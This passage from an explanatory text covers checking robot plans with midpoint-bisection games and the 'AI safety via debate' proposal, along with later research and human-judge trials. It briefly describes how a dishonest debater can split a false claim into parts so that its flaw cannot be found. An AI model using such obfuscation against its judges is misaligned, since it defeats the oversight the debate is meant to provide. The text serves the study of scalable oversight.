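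The supervisor asks the robot for the state after 524,288 steps instead of simulating every step. The challenger has run the counter too and compares this state with its own. If they agree, the error must be in the second half, and otherwise it must be in the first. The challenger says which half it disputes, and the robot names the state in the middle of that half. Each round halves the number of disputed steps, so after 20 rounds only one step is left. The supervisor applies the update rule once to check the robot's next state.

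A robot that reports the true states can't lose, because every step will pass the check. If the reported final state is wrong, a challenger with a correct record can always pick a half that begins with a correct state and ends with a wrong one. The game also works for plans that aren't determined by the task, as long as both sides can look up the plan's action at any step.

### Midpoints for a plan that may not exist

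The same game can settle whether a shorter plan exists, even one that nobody could write out. Suppose a challenger falsely claims that the two-parcel robot needs only 5 actions. It has to name a state that the robot can reach in three actions and from which two more lead to the goal. It says that the robot is then in C, holding both parcels. Dropping both parcels there does take two actions and reach the goal, so a program defending the robot's plan disputes the first three actions. The challenger then says that the robot is in B with both parcels after two actions. The robot can move from B to C in one action, so the defender disputes the first two. The challenger now has to name the state after one action. If it says that the robot is in A holding both parcels, the supervisor can see that this is false, because no single action picks up two parcels.

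This is the midpoint search from the proof that planning is in PSPACE, except that two players choose what to examine instead of a program trying everything. It can confirm very long refutations. In the earlier example of a 60-bit counter with a shortcut of cost 2⁶⁰, the only lower-cost plan has more than 10¹⁸ actions. The challenger can name any midpoint of that plan by writing a number in binary, and 60 rounds of halving are enough to check the challenger's claim.

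Defending an optimal plan against a false claim is much harder than settling the dispute about the counter's final state, where both sides only had to run the counter. At least one half of the challenger's claim must be impossible, but to know which, the defender has to decide whether the robot can get from one state to another in a certain number of actions. That is again a planning problem. If exactly one half is impossible in each of 20 rounds and the defender guesses, its chance of choosing correctly every time is about one in a million.

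### Debate as a method of AI safety

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more general version of this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal is meant for questions too hard for the person to answer alone. It relies on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

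"AI safety via debate" uses complexity theory to show what a judge limited to polynomial time can settle. If a single system presents an answer with a proof, the judge can settle the problems in NP. If two systems debate and both play optimally, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, including plan existence and optimality verification with costs written in binary. In theory, a supervisor who can check only one action could therefore learn whether a given plan is optimal. But optimal play may require far more computation than any real system has.

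Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this weakness in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many parts so that neither side can find the wrong one. The defender who can't tell which half of a plan is impossible is in the same position.

Later theoretical work aims to keep the honest side's computation manageable. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates about computations that can be broken into small steps. The honest side needs only a polynomial amount of work, even if its opponent can do exponentially more. Similarly, the honest side can win the dispute about the counter's final state by running the counter. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers have one system break a claim into parts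 while the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The honest side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, if the argument doesn't depend on very small differences in these estimates.

Trials with human judges have had mixed results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave people one argument for each of two answers, which did not make them more accurate. Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used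 language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent without any help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser.

Plans are in some ways a better subject for debate than stories. The judges in these trials had to weigh arguments, so a persuasive debater could mislead them, whereas a dispute about a plan ends with one action and one update rule, which a program can check exactly. The trials don't show how well an AI system would find the flaw in another system's plan.

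### When the challenger finds nothing

If the challenger returns no better plan, the supervisor has learned only as much as the challenger is good at finding one. Suppose half of a robot's plans are optimal, and the challenger finds a cheaper plan in 30 percent of the cases where one exists. When it finds nothing, the probability that the robot's plan is optimal rises from 50 percent to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 59 percent.

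With a challenger that finds 99 percent of the possible improvements, the probability would rise to 99 percent.

Asking a weak challenger many times may not help much. If it uses the same heuristic as the robot's planner, both may overlook the same plans, and ten failed attempts may be hardly more informative than one. It is better to use a different kind of planner, or one that also raises the lower bound, so that even after a failed search the supervisor knows how much better another plan could be.

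The supervisor can estimate a challenger's success rate by giving it plans that are known to be too long and counting how many it improves. But this requires tasks where someone has already found a shorter plan, and those tasks may be easier than the current one.
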